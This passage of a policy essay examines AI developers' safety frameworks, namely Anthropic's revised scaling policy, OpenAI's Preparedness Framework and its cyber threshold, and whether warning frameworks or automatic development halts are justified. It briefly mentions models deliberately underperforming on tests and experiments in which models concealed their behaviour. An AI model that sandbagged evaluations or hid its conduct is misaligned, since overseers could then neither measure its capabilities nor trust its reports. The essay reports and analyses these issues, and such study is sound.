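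A threshold also matters only if crossing it changes what the company does. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate the safeguards it plans to adopt itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

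When a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic still plans to do ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development work, and systematically check its models' behaviour. If it significantly redacts its published risk report on such a model, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The company would also delay development to contain the risk if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. That condition will be hard to meet while several companies release models of similar strength within weeks of each other.

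Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, and it uses two levels to classify them. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, and it now handles persuasion through usage rules and monitoring. It was also still developing evaluations for risks such as models deliberately underperforming in tests. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

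In August 2026 OpenAI applied the higher level. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after tests and expert assessments of an upcoming model called Astra, the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Acting when danger can't be ruled out amounts to setting a low warning threshold, which makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution.

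*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations behind its thresholds, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capability. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A competitor's release could therefore change OpenAI's response even if the indicator and the danger stayed the same.

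These choices now matter beyond the companies. GovAI reports that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a mistaken theory about which capabilities are dangerous could spread from a voluntary policy into regulation.

### Is a framework what's missing?

Some people argue that AI warnings lack a framework rather than data. They compare AI with Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, when different agencies held pieces of intelligence that nobody put together. Researchers already publish coding scores, figures on computing power, and experiments in which models concealed their behaviour, but safety researchers, economists and officials each study only their own part. On this view, governments should treat test results as strategic intelligence, examine the worst plausible outcomes, question the assumption that progress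 will be gradual, and agree in advance what to do at each threshold.

The argument is right that measurements need interpretation, as the Bayes example shows. But its historical cases are all failures. After an attack, investigators know which signals mattered and can see that nobody connected them. To judge whether a framework would have helped, they would also need to examine occasions when similar signals led to nothing, such as the Russian build-up near Ukraine in spring 2021.

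A framework can also be wrong. The Task Force had a framework and good data, but its model still failed to predict the Arab uprisings. French military intelligence knew about the Russian build-up before the invasion of Ukraine but misjudged what Russia would do, and a more unified system might have spread that mistake instead of correcting it.

Outsiders also lack some of the data they need on AI. No framework can supply research figures that companies withhold or incidents they have not yet disclosed.

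In some versions of the argument, AI systems should be judged only by capability, because their intentions are unclear. This is cautious, but it ignores much of the evidence that could distinguish a bad future from a good one. Iqbal, in *Forecasting Dashboard*, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will score at least 50% on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding test, by the end of 2026, and treats that score as a sign that self-improving AI is close. The score may well be a sign of faster research, but we would also see it in futures where AI speeds up research safely. Without evidence about how the systems behave, it should barely change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

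Supporters add that monitoring costs little and would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small, while failing to prepare for a real danger could be disastrous. This is a good reason to pay for evaluators and incident reporting, but a weaker one for costly automatic responses, such as halting development when a model crosses a threshold. Even with sign A, which is about as strong as the best signs in the sceptics' project, the risk after a warning is 31%, so more than two in three such halts would follow false alarms.
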